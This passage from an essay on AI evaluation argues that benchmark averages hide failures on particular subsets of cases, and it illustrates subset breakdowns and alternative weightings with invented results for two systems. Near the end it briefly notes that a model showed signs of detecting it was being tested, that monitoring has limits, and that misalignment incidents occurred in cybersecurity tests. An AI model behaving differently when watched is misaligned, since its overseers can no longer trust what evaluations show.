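An average can answer this question only when it is extremely high. Suppose a system has a headline score of $S$ and a subset makes up a share $w$ of the test. In the worst case, all of the errors fall in that subset, so

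$$\text{error rate on the subset} \le \frac{1-S}{w}.$$

The headline score that guarantees 90% accuracy on a subset therefore depends on the subset's size.

| Subset's share of the test | Headline score that guarantees 90% on it |
| --- | --- |
| 40% | 96% |
| 20% | 98% |
| 5% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 99.9% |

System A could score 93.9% and still fail every case in a subset that makes up 5% of the test. Errors won't usually be that concentrated, but only results for the subset can rule it out. Few benchmarks could provide the guarantee in the last two rows, because if even 1% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect system scores 99%.

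### Results by subset and by case

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) was an early call for such results. It gives examples of failures that an average hides. A system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Another AI system was better overall at breast cancer screening than six radiologists, yet it missed several cancers that all six had found.

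Burnell and colleagues recommend that researchers break results down by features likely to affect performance, and that benchmark builders vary those features systematically and label every case with them. They also want researchers to publish each system's result on each case, along with information about the case. An earlier analysis they cite found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. They attribute this partly to a research culture built around beating the previous best score, and partly to conferences' page limits.

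Case-by-case results let readers choose their own subsets. A radiologist who suspected that chest drains mattered could label the images and recompute the scores without running the model again. These results also make comparisons more precise. Systems A and B must disagree on at least 47 of their 1,000 cases. If they disagree on no others, the standard error of A's lead is about 0.7 points, compared with the one point that independent errors would give. A's lead is also 0.7 points, so it could still easily be due to chance, but readers would know this from the data without having to make assumptions about the errors.

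*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* makes a newer and stronger version of the case, attributing inflated claims about AI to the focus on aggregate scores. It comes with OpenEval, an archive of 10 million responses to 155,000 benchmark questions.

Publishing every question lets developers train on them, and Bean and colleagues advise benchmark builders to keep some back. A reasonable compromise would be to publish each private case's topic, difficulty and result without its text. Readers could then apply their own weights, though they couldn't look for features nobody had labelled.

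### How often do papers report more than a mean?

More often than the complaints suggest, at least when a benchmark first comes out. Bean and colleagues' reviewers recorded what each benchmark paper contained. (The published counts add up to slightly more than the 445 papers in the review.)

| What the paper provides | Yes | No |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores for subsets of the test | 363 | 91 |
| Information about each case, such as topic or difficulty | 322 | 126 |
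| A comparison with other benchmarks | 160 | 294 |
| A comparison with human performance | 146 | 305 |

About 80% of the papers report some scores for subsets. The figure is approximate because pairs of reviewers who read the same papers agreed on this question only 71% of the time. It also counts any kind of subset, including breakdowns by topic or source dataset, which may not help someone who wants to know about hard-to-check cases.

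Few of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so readers usually can't tell whether a low score on a subset reflects a real weakness or chance. Two-thirds had no human baseline, which makes it hard to judge who needs the system's help. Only 23 papers compared their results with a more realistic setting, although reviewers considered another 119 benchmarks realistic in themselves.

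### A profile and a table of weights

Testers could report a short profile beside the headline score, breaking results down by how hard people find the cases and how easily they can check the answers. Suppose people find the moderate cases in the invented test hard to do but easy to check, and could do 20 of the 50 hard-to-check cases themselves. The results might look like this, with approximate 95% margins of error for the small groups.

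| | Cases | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to do, easy to check | 800 | 98% | 95% |
| Hard to do, easy to check | 150 | 90% | 88% |
| Easy to do, hard to check | 20 | 60% (±21) | 80% (±18) |
| Hard to do, hard to check | 30 | 27% (±16) | 80% (±14) |

The last row applies to the parent with the medicine leaflet, and System A's figure there is alarming even at the top of its margin. In the third row, the margins are too wide to show which system is better, and dividing the test further would produce mostly noise. Burnell and colleagues give a similar warning about small slices.

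Testers would have to measure checkability, for instance by showing people wrong answers and counting how many they catch. Using AI judges to fill in the bottom rows would save less work than testers might hope. According to Hardt's essay, when the model being tested is at least as good as the AI judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human marks would.

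The other useful addition is a table that shows the result under several sets of weights.

| Weights | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The test's own shares | 93.9% | 93.2% |
| Hard-to-check cases left out | 96.7% | 93.9% |
| Hard-to-check cases count 4.1 times as much (the shopkeeper's ratio) | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| Three subsets count equally | 76.0% | 87.7% |
| Shares of delegated cases (30%, 30%, 40%) | 72.4% | 86.9% |

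A buyer can find the row closest to their own situation. If one system led in every row, readers could stop worrying about the weights. If it also led on every subset, no set of weights could change the order, and the plain average would be enough for choosing between the two systems.

### What do system cards show?

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and risks. The cards from late 2026 report much more than a single score, but they mostly divide the results by type of danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, goes through Anthropic's November card section by section, including those on biological threats, cybersecurity, safeguards, malicious influence campaigns and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. This arrangement suits a regulator deciding whether a release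 is safe, but someone deciding whether to hand over a contract would need the results divided differently.

Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 names individual cybersecurity tests, including ExploitBench and OSS-Fuzz, and its summary says that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all of them. This comparison ranks the two models. The summary separately assesses the level of risk, raising its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity tests.

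Anthropic also uses a single scale. A changelog entry in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview mentions an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on Ho and colleagues' method. Such a scale is good for comparing successive models.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026 and expanded its account of the limits of the alignment tests six days later. In the change log, OpenAI wrote that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should also consider the remaining failures, the limits of monitoring and signs that the model detected it was being tested.

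News coverage tends to report averages. The Next Web (2026) reported that Astra's hallucination rate had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%. That is a large improvement and good evidence that Astra makes things up less often overall. But if the rate is a share of all the questions in the test, Astra could still hallucinate on up to 84% of the questions about a topic that makes up a twentieth of the test. A gap that wide is very unlikely, but someone who plans to ask only about that topic needs the rate for that topic.
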